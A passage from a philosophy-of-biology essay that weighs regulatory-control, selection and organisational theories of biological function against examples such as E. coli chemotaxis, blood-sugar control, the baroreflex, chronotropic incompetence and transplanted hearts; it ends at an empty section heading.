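The bacterium *E. coli* moves by turning its flagella, which are whip-like filaments, and it has only two ways of moving. When it turns them counter-clockwise, it swims in a straight line. When it turns them clockwise, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a random direction. It cannot steer, but it still reaches food.

Receptors in the bacterium's membrane detect chemicals such as nutrients, and the Che proteins link these receptors to the flagella. If the concentration of a nutrient is rising, the bacterium keeps swimming straight. If it is falling, the Che proteins make the flagella rotate clockwise, and the bacterium tumbles and sets off again. This process, called chemotaxis, brings the bacterium closer to food over time because it cuts short movements in the wrong direction.

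According to González de Prado and Saborido, the Che system and its receptors regulate the bacterium's swimming. Swimming towards the nutrient continues because it leads to higher concentrations, so reaching them is its purpose. Swimming away is a failure because the regulator tends to cut it short. Their account also fits two features that philosophers have long associated with purposeful behaviour. The bacterium is persistent because it returns to its course when something pushes it off, and flexible because it can do this from many starting points.

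Each tumble leaves the bacterium pointing in a random direction, so a healthy one must often set off the wrong way. By the definition, each of these attempts is a failure, although nothing is wrong with the bacterium. This is harmless as a description of behaviour, but a doctor who calls an organ dysfunctional usually means something more serious. We might call a part dysfunctional in this narrower sense when it stays off course even though the regulator is acting to correct it. For example, a bacterium whose flagella could not turn clockwise would go on swimming away from food however strongly the Che proteins prompted it to tumble. González de Prado and Saborido do not draw this distinction, but their account allows it.

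The body controls blood sugar by stimulating and restraining processes that are already going on. After a meal, blood glucose rises. Beta cells in the pancreas detect the rise and release the hormone insulin, which makes the liver convert glucose into glycogen, its stored form. Insulin also makes muscle and fat cells take in more glucose, and it restrains the breakdown of glycogen, which would put glucose back into the blood. Alpha cells, also in the pancreas, release another hormone, glucagon, which raises blood glucose again.

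On the control account, what the liver ought to do depends on the state of the blood. When there is too little glucose, the liver ought to release some, because glucagon promotes its release. When there is too much, the liver ought to stop, because insulin inhibits that release. A list of what livers can do would include both storing and releasing glucose, but we could not tell from it which of them a particular liver should be doing at a given time.

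Type 2 diabetes shows why the definition of failure refers to what the regulator tends to do. The liver and other tissues respond weakly to insulin, so the liver may go on releasing glucose when the blood already has too much. The liver counts as failing because insulin still tends to reduce this release, even though its effect is too weak.

### Whether a cause can set a standard

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that, however completely we describe something in natural terms, it remains an open question whether the thing is good. A sceptic could use this argument against the control account by granting that insulin counteracts a rise in blood sugar and still asking what is wrong with the rise. Mark Bedau has similarly argued that a purely causal explanation leaves out the value in purposes.

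González de Prado and Saborido point out that the standard is modest and compare it with the rules of a game. If children make up a game and treat a certain throw as good, it is a good throw in that game, and there is no further fact for them to be wrong about. Similarly, diners' reactions determine what counts as polite at their table, even if the custom is a bad one.

Children and diners approve of some things and object to others, so these comparisons show only that reactions can set a standard when the people reacting have a view about what ought to happen. Insulin has no such view, and the sceptic doubts that anything could set a standard without one. Schroeder's saltshaker does not answer this doubt either, because his hand moves it with an intention.

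The better reply is that the argument is conditional. If a selection theorist thinks that natural selection can set a standard for hearts, although it too is a mindless cause, she can't object that regulators are only causes. This won't persuade someone who thinks that no causal process can set a standard, and González de Prado and Saborido leave that dispute for another occasion.

### Whether selection needs competitors

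A selection theorist can object more specifically that different levels of blood sugar don't compete, since a person has only one level at a time. Selection normally operates among alternatives, and Garson requires those alternatives to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances.

González de Prado and Saborido argue that selection does not require rivals. If a student is the only entrant for an award and wins it by passing an exam, the exam has selected her, because she would not have won the award if she had failed. Similarly, a regulator selects a behaviour if it would have inhibited that behaviour for having different effects.

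This seems right, and an example of Schroeder's supports it. He imagines a girl born, by luck, with the hearing part of her brain already arranged as it is in a normal adult, so learning never selects this arrangement over a worse one. If brain structures got their functions only when learning selected them over alternatives, hers would have no function, and on the theories of mind he criticises, she could not represent sounds. Yet she would behave just like other people who can hear. It would be very strange if she lacked this ability just because her brain was right from the start. On a control account, the structure still has a function, provided that something in her brain controls it.

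Without competition, the conditions on a regulator have to exclude all the unwanted cases by themselves. The tumour example suggests they may not be strict enough.

### Whether a regulator can malfunction

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells, and the pancreas can no longer make enough insulin. Any doctor would say that the pancreas has failed. But on the control account, a regulator such as the pancreas sets a standard only for the part it regulates. If nothing regulates the pancreas, it has no standard to fall short of and so cannot have failed.

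González de Prado and Saborido accept this for organisms with only one regulator. They reply that complicated organisms have many regulators, some of which regulate others, so one can malfunction by the standard another sets. For example, gut hormones prompt the pancreas to release insulin after a meal, so a pancreas that releases none is failing to do what they promote. The liver, by contrast, may no longer count as failing when it releases too much glucose, because little or no insulin is left to restrain it. This also seems right, since the fault is in the pancreas.

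But the same question then arises about the gut. The chain of regulators must either end or lead back to an earlier regulator. If it ends, the last regulator cannot malfunction. If it leads back, any regulator can malfunction, but two that go wrong together might each still be doing what the other regulates it to do. González de Prado and Saborido don't say which they expect, and leave the structure of such networks for later work.

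They can also appeal to natural selection, which they accept as another source of functions. Selection presumably favoured pancreases that controlled blood sugar, which would give the pancreas a function even if nothing regulated it. This is probably enough for real animals, but it makes the function depend on history, and the control account was attractive in Swampman's case because it avoided that. Swampman's last regulator has no ancestors and nothing regulates it, so neither account gives it a function and it could never be faulty. Schroeder is willing to accept something like this, since he says that whatever gives a brain structure its function need not have a function itself.

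### An internal estimate of fitness

Another proposal is that a single process controls all of an organism's functions. Van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, suggests that every living thing contains a process, which he calls X, that estimates the organism's own fitness, by which he means its present capacity and tendency to survive and reproduce. X uses whatever the organism can detect that bears on its fitness, such as how much food is nearby or how well its blood is circulating, to produce a running estimate, *x*. X would usually be spread through the body, and in animals with brains much of it would be in the nervous system.

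The estimate controls how much random variation there is in what the organism does. This variation is roughly proportional to 1/*x*, so it rises as the estimate falls. An animal that is doing well has little reason to change, but one that is doing badly and has no ready-made response is more likely to be saved by trying something new than by carrying on. Over many generations, X is also supposed to affect how much inherited traits vary.

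Van Hateren's example is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. If a chemical interferes with it, ordinary feedback detects the shortage of oxygen and changes the animal's breathing. On his theory, the shortage also lowers *x*, the animal's estimated fitness, and its behaviour becomes more variable. The animal may then find, by chance, a less energetic way of life that it can sustain with less oxygen. If so, *x* rises again, its behaviour becomes less variable, and it keeps to the new way of life.

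On this theory, a part has a function if and only if X monitors how well it performs. We word the function according to whether a given performance raises or lowers the estimate. Good circulation raises it, so the heart is for pumping blood and not for failing to pump it. A failing heart keeps its function because X still monitors it and lowers the estimate accordingly. Swampman has the same X as Davidson, so his organs have the same functions.

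This differs from González de Prado and Saborido's account, in which the regulator acts on the part that is going wrong. X might instead respond to a weak heart by changing where the animal looks for food. Monitoring is enough for the heart to have a function, even if nothing acts to restore its pumping. The theory also suggests how the process at the top could do badly, which is by estimating fitness inaccurately. But van Hateren would still have to explain why an inaccurate estimate is a failure and not merely a number that differs from the animal's real fitness.

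The larger problem is that nobody has found X. Van Hateren calls it a conjecture without direct evidence, and says it would be very hard to notice by accident because its effects are random. In his computer models, populations with such a mechanism outcompeted populations whose variability was fixed at the best level. He also cites the tumbling of *E. coli* and the higher mutation rates of cells under stress as circumstantial evidence, though he grants that these may have other explanations.

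He also tests the theory against fifteen intuitions about functions that Arno Wouters collected from the literature, and reports that it agrees with all of them. This agreement supports the theory less than it seems to, because he cannot examine X and instead decides what it monitors by asking what would have been useful for it to monitor as it evolved. For instance, he excludes the sound of the heart because side effects played no part in the evolution of X. So for now, his verdicts rest on much the same evidence as a selection theorist's. González de Prado and Saborido at least rely on regulators that physiologists can examine in the laboratory.

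## How control signals define what the heart should do

González de Prado and Saborido apply the control account to blood sugar and swimming bacteria, but not to the nerves that regulate the heart. They might not accept every step of the arguments below, which extend their definition to the heart. The heart is a good test because nerves and hormones clearly regulate it, and because a transplanted heart still works even though its nerves have been cut.

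### The pressure reflex

Blood pressure in the arteries changes whenever a person stands up, strains or bleeds, and a fast reflex corrects much of the change. *Barosensory vessel mechanics and the vascular sympathetic baroreflex* (Hughes, Moore and Lord, 2023) calls this pressure "the controlled variable of the cardiovascular system". The reflex's sensors are nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and the carotid sinuses, widened parts of the main arteries in the neck. According to *Neurocardiology*, Hering reported the carotid sensors in the 1920s, when he found that stimulating them slowed the heart and lowered the pressure.

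*Autonomic dysfunction and hemodynamic management after acute spinal cord injury* traces the route through the brainstem. When pressure falls, the reflex works as follows:

1. The artery walls stretch less, so the nerve endings send fewer impulses to a cluster of cells in the brainstem called the nucleus tractus solitarius.
2. That cluster then gives less stimulation to the cells that drive the vagus nerve. The vagus slows the heart, so the heart speeds up when vagal activity drops.
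3. The same cluster normally holds back the sympathetic nerves through a chain of inhibitory cells. This restraint weakens, and the sympathetic nerves become more active.
4. The sympathetic nerves make the heart beat faster and harder, and they narrow the small arteries.
5. Pressure rises again, the artery walls stretch more, and the response fades.

When pressure is too high, each step reverses. Hughes and colleagues explain that the vagal nerves in the reflex mainly control the heart's rate and output, while the sympathetic nerves mainly control the vessels. They also cite experiments by Ogoh and colleagues in which the heart made most of the correction at first and the vessels took over later.

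This reflex appears to meet the conditions that González de Prado and Saborido set for a regulator. The receptors and brainstem cells are distinct from the heart, they respond to a specific change, and the rest of the body keeps them alive. The heart can also beat without them, so its activity is partly independent of theirs.

### What happens when a person stands up

Two equations connect the heart to the pressure. The first, which *Heart Failure with Preserved Ejection Fraction* gives in words, says how much blood the heart pumps each minute:

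cardiac output = heart rate × stroke volume

Stroke volume is the amount of blood that leaves the heart with each beat. The second equation is approximate, because it ignores the low pressure in the veins:

mean arterial pressure = cardiac output × resistance

Resistance is how hard it is to push blood through the vessels, and it rises when the small arteries narrow.

When someone stands up, blood settles in the legs, less of it returns to the heart, and stroke volume falls. The figures below are invented to make the arithmetic easy, but the directions of change are typical.

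| | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Stroke volume (ml) | Output (litres per minute) | Resistance (mmHg per litre per minute) | Pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying down | 60 | 75 | 4.5 | 20 | 90 |
| Standing, before the reflex acts | 60 | 50 | 3.0 | 20 | 60 |
| Standing, after the reflex acts | 75 | 50 | 3.75 | 24 | 90 |

Without the reflex, pressure would fall by a third, and this person might well faint. If the heart made the whole correction by beating faster, its rate would have to reach 90 beats per minute. It only reaches 75 because the vessels also narrow. Pressure returns to its original level, but output is still a sixth lower than when the person was lying down.

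### Rate, flow or pressure

When the person stands up, the reflex promotes a faster and stronger heartbeat. But this change has several effects, and the control account does not give the heart a function until we know which effect explains why the reflex promotes the change.

One candidate for what the heart should do is to beat at the rate the nerves signal. The nerves act most directly on heart rate, but the reflex does not detect it. Suppose the heart reaches the signalled rate of 75 beats a minute, but each beat pumps so little that the pressure stays at 60. The reflex will keep pushing the rate up, although the heart is already doing what was signalled. If the heart beats 70 times a minute and pumps a little more with each beat, the pressure may be fine and nothing will correct the rate. So the reflex seems to control the rate only as a means to something else.

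I don't think flow is quite the right answer, though it is a more natural candidate because most people would say that the heart is for moving blood. *Baroreflex and chemoreflex interaction in high-altitude exposure* even describes the reflex as a mechanism that keeps cardiac output at normal levels. But suppose a drug narrows the vessels of the person lying down, raising resistance from 20 to 25. If output stays at 4.5 litres a minute, the pressure rises to about 112. A mechanism for keeping output normal would not change what the heart is doing, because output is already normal. The actual reflex slows the heart, which lowers output below normal to bring the pressure down.

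That leaves pressure, which is also what Hughes and colleagues say the system controls. Strictly speaking, the nerve endings respond to stretch. *Endovascular Baroreflex Amplification for Resistant Hypertension* describes an experiment in which researchers encased a carotid sinus in plaster so that it could not expand. Raising the pressure inside it then did not change how often the nerve endings fired. This is a problem for the view that a part's function is whatever its regulator detects, because that view implausibly implies that the heart's function is to stretch a few small patches of artery wall.

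González de Prado and Saborido could reply by comparing the heart with their bacterium. They say the purpose of its swimming is to reach higher concentrations of the nutrient, not to keep its receptors occupied, even though the receptors react only to molecules that reach them. Similarly, we could say the reflex promotes a faster heartbeat for its effect on pressure and uses stretch only to detect pressure. This reply is sensible, but it depends on stretch being a good guide to pressure in normal conditions. An artery in plaster is obviously not normal, but we need a basis for saying so, and Millikan has argued that only history can provide one.

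Normal conditions are harder to specify when the arteries change slowly. Even in healthy people, arteries stiffen and blood pressure rises with age, and Hughes and colleagues report that the reflex then operates around a higher pressure. They also cite animal studies in which the nerve endings became less active after a long period of high pressure. A reflex that has adjusted will resist a return to the old, lower pressure. The control account then seems to imply that the heart ought to help keep the pressure high, even if this is slowly damaging the patient's arteries. A doctor would say that the reflex is now keeping the pressure too high.

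To match the doctor's judgment, the control account needs a standard for the reflex itself. Ellis and Kopel (2019), in *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics*, point out that no law of physics fixes the body's normal temperature, and they attribute it to evolution. The same is presumably true of blood pressure. But if past selection determines which pressure the reflex should maintain, the control account depends on the rival selection account for its most important value.

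"Holding pressure" is a slightly odd way to describe what hearts are for. Ellis and Kopel write that the heart exists to circulate blood and its pacemaker cells exist to set its rhythm, and that working biologists take such functions for granted. The heart also can't hold pressure by itself, because pressure depends on the vessels as well. On the control account, its function would be to help hold pressure by pumping more when the pressure is low and less when it is high.

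In a healthy body, a heart that keeps the pressure steady also circulates blood, since pumping is the only way it can raise pressure, so a defender of the account could say that the first task includes the second. But if the small arteries narrowed enough, a heart could keep the pressure at 90 while hardly any blood reached the tissues, and the pressure receptors would not detect the problem. Steady pressure is useful because it lets each organ take the blood it needs by widening its own vessels, much as steady pressure in the water mains lets each house fill a bath. The reflex, however, doesn't detect what the organs need. The body has other regulators, including receptors that respond to the chemistry of the blood. A fuller version of the account would have to include them, along with a rule for what the heart ought to do when they conflict.

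### When the heart does not follow the signal

The control account better distinguishes two ways a heartbeat can be wrong. The heart may fail to respond to a good signal, or the signal itself may be bad even though the heart responds to it correctly.

The usual example of the first is chronotropic incompetence, which Brubaker and Kitzman (2011) define broadly in *Chronotropic Incompetence* as the heart's inability to raise its rate to match activity or demand. It matters because faster beating accounts for most of the extra blood the heart pumps during exercise. According to *Running on empty*, a healthy person's heart rate rises about 2.5-fold at peak exercise and stroke volume about 1.5-fold, so output nearly quadruples.

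Researchers most often define chronotropic incompetence as failure to reach 80% of the expected heart rate reserve during exercise, according to Kusumoto, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2019) in *2018 ACC/AHA/HRS guideline on the evaluation and management of patients with bradycardia*. The expected reserve is the predicted maximum heart rate, which is 220 minus the patient's age, less the resting rate. For example, a 50-year-old with a resting rate of 70 has a predicted maximum of 170 and an expected reserve of 100. To reach the threshold, this patient's heart rate has to rise by at least 80 beats per minute, to 150. If it peaks at 140, it has used only 70% of the reserve, and the patient meets the definition of chronotropic incompetence.

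This is less exact than it looks. The guideline notes that some researchers prefer a different formula for the maximum, that others stress sex and other illnesses, and that age alone probably can't settle the diagnosis. Other studies use a cutoff of 80% or 85% of the predicted maximum instead of the reserve. With a peak of 140, the same 50-year-old would meet the 80% cutoff but not the 85% one. *Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing in Patients with Cardiac Pacemakers* (Caloian, Caloian and colleagues, 2026) cites prevalence estimates ranging from 9% to 89%, which differ mainly because of the choice of threshold.

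These tests compare the heart's activity with what doctors expect at the patient's age, or with how hard the body is working, rather than with the nerve signals the heart receives. This is partly because those signals are difficult to record. Hughes and colleagues describe a technique for recording sympathetic nerves with a fine needle, but say that researchers have only recently made the first recordings from the vagus nerve in a human neck. Without that comparison, a patient whose nerves send too weak a signal and a patient whose heart ignores a strong one can easily receive the same diagnosis.

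The control account would separate these patients by cause, and I think that is right. *Chronotropic Incompetence Predicts Reduced Survival and Exercise Capacity in Heart Failure* attributes the condition in heart failure to prolonged overactivity of the sympathetic nerves, which leaves the heart with fewer and less sensitive receptors for their signals. The signal is strong but the heart no longer responds properly, much as the liver responds weakly to insulin in type 2 diabetes. *Chronotropic incompetence in a young adult* (2004) reports a 34-year-old man in whom the fault lay in the sinus node, the heart's patch of pacemaker cells. But *Orthostatic hypotension in continuous-flow LVADs*, which is about patients with implanted pumps, also lists nerve failure and drugs that limit heart rate as causes. When the nerves have failed, the heart isn't getting the signal to speed up, so it would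 be wrong to call the heart the faulty part. A low peak rate may even mean only that the patient stopped exercising before the body needed a higher one.

The control account also explains why a slow heartbeat is not a fault in itself. The guideline cites a definition of a slow heart rate as one under 60 beats a minute, except in well-trained athletes. It describes people in whom strong vagal activity during sleep stops some beats in the upper chambers from reaching the lower ones, often without symptoms. On the control account, these hearts are doing what they should, because the vagus is slowing them. A heart that beat just as slowly while the sympathetic nerves were strongly signalling it to speed up would be failing.

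Cardiologists, however, probably decide whom to treat by how the patient is doing, rather than by whether the heart responds to its nerves. For disease of the sinus node, the guideline sets no minimum heart rate below which a patient needs a pacemaker, and states that symptoms are nearly always the only reason to treat. The two standards usually agree, since a heart that doesn't respond to its nerves tends to leave the patient breathless when climbing stairs, but they give different answers when the signal itself is the problem.

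### When the heart follows a harmful signal

In a vasovagal faint, which the sight of blood can trigger in some people, vagal activity suddenly increases. Kusumoto and colleagues explain that this usually slows the sinus node or stops it for a while, and sometimes blocks the signal between the chambers. The blood vessels often widen at the same time. Heart rate and resistance both fall, so blood pressure drops sharply, the brain gets too little blood, and the person collapses.

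A heart that slows during a faint need not be faulty, because a healthy heart slows when the vagus nerve acts on it strongly. A heart that kept beating at 70 beats a minute would be failing to respond to that signal. If the heart's function were simply to beat at the rate the nerves signal, a heart that stopped for several seconds during a faint would be working perfectly, and one that kept beating at 70 and kept the person conscious would be defective.

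On the pressure view, by contrast, the heart's behaviour is a failure, because the pressure reflex normally counteracts a slowing of the heart while pressure is falling. This answer is better, since something has clearly gone wrong, but it seems to attribute a fault in the nerves to a healthy heart.

A heart can fail to do what it should without being dysfunctional, just as the bacterium can set off in the wrong direction although nothing is wrong with it. During the faint, the vagus nerve slows the heart too much, and the heart would speed up again if the nerve signals changed. The slow beating is therefore a failure, but the heart is not dysfunctional. In chronotropic incompetence, the nerves may be driving the heart as hard as they can with little response, so the heart counts as dysfunctional. Cardiologists would probably divide the cases in the same way.

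We still have to explain what is wrong with the nerves. The vagal cells that slow the heart in a faint are also part of the pressure reflex, so it isn't obvious whether the reflex has gone wrong or some other process has overridden it. If it has been overridden, the reflex gives us a standard by which the vagal signal is a mistake. If the reflex itself has gone wrong, we need another regulator to set its standard, and the regress of regulators begins again. A selection theorist can at least ask whether ancestors who fainted like this did better or worse than those who didn't, a question that may be hard to answer but doesn't depend on another regulator.

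### The transplanted heart

A transplanted heart starts working without its vagal and sympathetic nerves. If these nerves gave the heart its function, we would expect a heart without them to have a different function or none.

The clearest change is in the resting heart rate. *Exercise intolerance and impaired aerobic capacity in heart transplant recipients* gives a typical rate of 90 to 110 beats a minute, and *Care of Adult Heart Transplant Recipients by the Primary Care Provider* gives 90 to 130. The transplanted heart beats faster because the vagus nerve no longer slows it. In most people, the vagus slows the heart all the time, which partly explains a resting rate of 60 or 70.

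The nerves' role is clearer during exercise. A normal heart speeds up almost at once. According to *Prevention and Rehabilitation After Heart Transplantation*, the rate of a heart without nerves does not rise for the first few minutes. It then climbs slowly, and *Changes in Resting and Exercise Hemodynamics Early After Heart Transplantation* reports peaks as low as 133 beats per minute. The rate may keep rising after the patient stops. *Heart rate response during cardiopulmonary exercise in the denervated heart* (Ono, Iwahana and colleagues, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man who took the same kind of exercise test before and after his transplant. His old heart, assisted by an implanted pump, reached its highest rate at peak exercise. After the transplant, his heart rate rose slowly and smoothly, and was highest only after peak exercise.

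The amount of blood pumped changes much less. The review of exercise intolerance finds that output is normal or only mildly reduced at rest and during moderate exercise. At peak exercise it is 30 to 43% lower than in people of the same age, because the heart can't speed up enough, contract as strongly or fill as well. So these patients' hearts pump adequately for most of the day but fall short when the body needs a lot of blood quickly.

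Two kinds of adjustment remain. One is the Frank–Starling mechanism, by which heart muscle contracts more strongly when more blood has stretched it. During exercise, more blood returns from the working muscles, so each beat pumps more. The other is the heart's response to catecholamines, hormones such as adrenaline that make it beat faster and harder once enough of them have reached it through the blood. The effects of drugs confirm which controls still work. According to the guide for primary care doctors, atropine, which normally speeds up the heart by blocking the vagus, does not change the rate of a transplanted heart. Drugs that act directly on the heart's receptors, such as beta blockers, are still effective.

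Only the hormones count as regulators in González de Prado and Saborido's sense. The Frank–Starling mechanism is a property of the heart muscle and, like the marble in the bowl, has no separate part that detects a change and acts on it. But the hormones come from a separate system that responds to the body's activity. The control account can therefore still give a transplanted heart a function, because hormones regulate it. Transplants do not refute the account, but they do suggest that nervous signals are not what makes the heart a pump.

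If standards that come from control end when the control ends, as Schroeder says, then any standard requiring the heart to follow the vagus nerve ends when a transplant surgeon cuts that nerve. This seems correct. A transplanted heart that beats 100 times a minute while the patient sleeps isn't violating that standard, because the vagus no longer reaches it. Doctors do say that transplant patients have chronotropic incompetence, but they are comparing the heart rate with what the body needs, and the failure is in the nerve connection.

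Nerves can also grow back. The primary care guide says that doctors can observe partial regrowth of the sympathetic nerves a year after the operation, and *Cardiac Denervation and Reinnervation After Heart Transplantation* reports that patients with signs of regrowth do significantly better in exercise tests. On Schroeder's view, the old standard applies to their hearts again as nervous control returns. This too is plausible, because a heart that does not respond to regrown nerves has a fault it did not have when there were no nerves to respond to.

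The standard for pumping doesn't come and go like this. If a transplanted heart's valves leak on the first day, the heart is already defective, even though its nerves haven't regrown. The standard doesn't seem to depend on hormones either. If the patient takes enough of a beta blocker to make the heart almost insensitive to adrenaline, some other regulator may still affect it slightly, but pumping blood is just as much its function as before.

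A donor heart in a cold box on its way to the hospital is an even clearer case. It has no nerves, receives no hormones and is not beating. If someone drops the box and tears the heart's wall, the tear counts as damage because the heart will not be able to pump. Schroeder could say that the surgeon's intention to put the heart in a patient and have it pump supplies the standard, as his own intention did for the saltshaker. But then the heart would be for pumping in the way that a stapler is for stapling, because somebody plans to use it. That is strange, because the heart was already for pumping blood an hour earlier, when nobody had any plans for it.

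González de Prado and Saborido can reply that when a heart in the body stops pumping, blood pressure falls to almost nothing and the reflex responds as strongly as it can. In a person with intact nerves, the reflex therefore counteracts a failure to pump, so pumping has a purpose on their definition. After a transplant, the patient's brain still responds to a fall in pressure by releasing hormones and by narrowing the vessels, whose nerves the surgeon has mostly left alone. So on the control account, a stopped heart has failed, as long as it is in a body that can respond.

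I think this gets the right result for not quite the right reason. Cutting the nerves removes one of the things that would counteract a stopped heart, but stopping is still just as much a failure. González de Prado and Saborido adopt a definition from Bich and his colleagues in which a regulator modulates activity that is already keeping the organism going, and this suggests why. The vagus slows a beat that the heart itself produces, and the sympathetic nerves speed it up and strengthen it. These signals can settle whether 60 or 150 beats a minute is right at a given moment, which we could not work out from the heart's ancestry or structure. They do much less to explain why the heart should pump at all. González de Prado and Saborido can accept this, since they allow purposes to have other sources, and one obvious source is the body's need for the blood that the heart pumps.

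## Function as a contribution to keeping the organism going

Heart muscle needs oxygen and nutrients, and it gets them from the blood it pumps. If the heart stops for long, the body dies and the heart dies with it. On the organisational account, pumping is the heart's function because it helps to keep the body going, which in turn keeps the heart going.

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) wanted a single fact to explain both why a heart exists and what it contributes now. The selected-effects account explains why hearts exist, but only through the effects of earlier hearts, so it leaves out what this heart contributes today. Cummins's account describes the present animal but doesn't explain why it has a heart. If this heart is still here partly because it pumped yesterday, then its pumping helps explain why it is there and also supports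 the body now. This also satisfies both clauses of Wright's definition of function, without any reference to ancestors.

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning and draws in fresh air. But Mossio and colleagues deny that anything in a flame has a function, because everything in it contributes in the same way, by producing the flame. An organism builds many distinct parts that contribute to keeping it going in different ways. The leak in Boorse's hose has no function on their account either, because it isn't part of a system that builds and repairs it.

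### Constraints and closure

Later work describes the loop more exactly by using the notion of a constraint, which is a structure that channels a process. Bich, in *Biological Organization*, gives two conditions for a structure C to constrain a process P:

- Over the time that P takes, P leaves C unchanged.
- Over that same time, C makes an observable difference to how P goes.

An enzyme, for example, holds two molecules in position so that they react more easily, and the reaction leaves the enzyme unchanged. An artery is a larger constraint. Its wall stretches and springs back with each heartbeat, and it directs blood to the kidney. Without the artery, the blood would leak out in all directions.

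Over months, however, the artery wall wears out and the body has to rebuild it, which requires other constraints. There is closure of constraints when each constraint in a network depends on others in the network for its production or upkeep, and others depend on it in turn. A simplified loop through the heart looks like this:

1. The heart and arteries deliver blood to the lining of the gut, which keeps the lining alive.
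2. The lining absorbs amino acids from food.
3. The heart and arteries use these amino acids to replace their own worn-out proteins.

"Closure" refers only to this pattern of dependence. The body still has to take in food and oxygen from outside.

Closure requires more than a cycle of events. Water evaporates, falls as rain and evaporates again, but the cycle doesn't build the structures that make it possible. Garson argued in 2017 that the organisational account is too broad because it would attribute functions to panic disorder, in which fear causes more fear. Bich uses this distinction to reply that panic reinforces a behaviour but does not produce or maintain the structures that generate it. The reply works for panic, but it requires us to identify which things are constraints. Cusimano and Sterner doubt that there is always a single answer, and think it may depend on what the biologist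 is trying to explain.

### When a part has a function

Mossio and colleagues say that a type of part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- The part contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
- That organisation produces and maintains the part.
- The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces various structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

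The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which carries nutrients to cells, removes their waste and helps to steady the body's temperature. The body builds the heart and keeps it alive, and it also builds lungs, kidneys and many other parts.

The second condition separates things that have functions from things that are merely useful. Oxygen and gravity help keep us alive, but our bodies don't make them, so on this account they have no function. The same is true of an electronic pacemaker. A transplanted heart is harder to classify, because the donor's body built it and the recipient's body maintains it. The best answer is probably that the recipient's body also produces the heart gradually, as it replaces the heart's proteins.

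While the heart is in its cold box, though, no body is maintaining it and it isn't contributing to one. The account can still give it a function because the definition applies to types, and this is a heart. But then something other than its present role must make it a heart, and the obvious candidate is its structure, as on Rubner's view.

A part can have a function without being indispensable. Cummins could live without his left kidney, and blind people live without sight. Mossio and colleagues say that an organism can often keep itself going in several ways, which they call regimes of self-maintenance. Sight contributes to one such regime. Someone who goes blind has to shift to another, with new ways of finding food and getting about.

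This helps with kidneys and eyes, but it also exposes a weakness. A critic can say that the account joins two separate conditions, that a part helps the body and that the body makes the part, without connecting them. The two are connected in the heart's case, because the body can't maintain the heart unless the heart pumps. But a blind person's body usually goes on maintaining the eyes, so sight isn't necessary for the eyes' upkeep, and "it is there because it sees" is much less convincing than "it is there because it pumps". Mossio and colleagues can say that sight is necessary for a sighted person's particular way of living, but this explains why that way of living persists, not why the eyes do.

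The account also counts a wide range of effects as functions. Mossio and colleagues allow that noses may have the function of supporting glasses, and that the heart's sounds may have a function because they help doctors diagnose illness and so help keep the patient and the heart alive. They call these functions secondary. A part's primary function is its contribution to the most basic regime that produces and maintains it, and for the heart this is pumping. The distinction is sensible, but most people would say that supporting glasses isn't a function of noses at all. By the same reasoning, an irregular heartbeat that leads a doctor to save a patient's life seems to get a secondary function, which is even harder to accept.

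Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, has a stricter test that might exclude some of these cases. On this test, a part has a function only if the other parts of the organism rely on what it does. He imagines a farmer who unknowingly gives more food to brown-eyed rabbits. Brown eyes help these rabbits survive, but the rest of the rabbit's body doesn't depend on that effect. In contrast, the other parts of the body clearly rely on the heart's pumping, though not on its sounds.

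### Why making the parts is not enough

Closure explains how an organism comes to have its parts, but not how it uses them. The bacterium *Synechococcus* makes food by photosynthesis, which releases oxygen. It also has to capture nitrogen, using an enzyme that oxygen poisons. It therefore photosynthesises by day and captures nitrogen by night, and an internal clock switches the relevant genes on and off. A complete list of the bacterium's parts and what each one helps to produce would leave out this timing, which the bacterium needs to stay alive.

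Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, revises the account to deal with cases like this. He criticises the version he helped to write in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (Mossio and Bich 2014), which based purpose on self-determination. A system determines itself in this sense when the effects of its activity help determine the conditions for its own existence. Bich now thinks this theory explains too little, because organisms don't run all their processes all the time. Cells divide only at certain moments and make only the proteins they currently need. He also thinks the theory may cover too much, since it gave no clear reason to deny that whirlpools have purposes.

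His remedy is to put regulatory control at the centre of the account. A regulator is a second-order constraint, meaning a constraint that acts on other constraints. Many bacteria, for example, use five enzymes to make the amino acid tryptophan. When tryptophan is plentiful, two molecules of it attach to a repressor protein, which then blocks the genes for those enzymes. When tryptophan runs short, the repressor comes off the DNA and the cell starts making its own tryptophan. The repressor is a second-order constraint because it controls whether the cell makes the enzymes, which themselves channel a chemical process. Bich argues that no living thing could achieve closure without such controls. A whirlpool has at most one constraint and nothing that could regulate it, so the revised account excludes it. Whether the account also excludes ecosystems remains an open question.

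González de Prado and Saborido took much of their notion of a regulator from Bich and his colleagues, so the two views are easy to confuse. But Bich and his colleagues also require a regulator's activity to help maintain the organism. For them, self-maintenance sets the standard, and regulation enables the organism to meet it as conditions change. On the control account, regulation itself sets the standard, whether or not it benefits the organism.

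This account gives better answers in several cases that caused trouble for the control account. Feeding a tumour does not keep the patient alive, so it isn't a function of the blood vessels that grow towards the tumour. A pressure reflex that has adjusted to a harmful pressure is failing to that extent. A transplanted heart must meet the same standard for pumping as any other heart, because the body still needs the blood.

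Bich supports the difference with philosopher Hans Jonas's 1953 objection to cybernetics. Jonas distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. A thermostat, or any other feedback mechanism considered by itself, serves a purpose but has none of its own. By this reasoning, the pressure reflex shares in a purpose only because it belongs to a body that it helps maintain.

Bich uses the same idea to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic purpose. A system's purpose is intrinsic when what the system does helps to keep itself in existence. It is extrinsic when the goal is something else, as with a tool that has a goal only for its designer or user. One thing can have both kinds of purpose. Yeast makes bread rise for the baker, but what it does also matters to its own survival. A pacemaker has only an extrinsic purpose, since it does not maintain itself by pacing a heart.

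### Too slow, in the wrong direction, or absent

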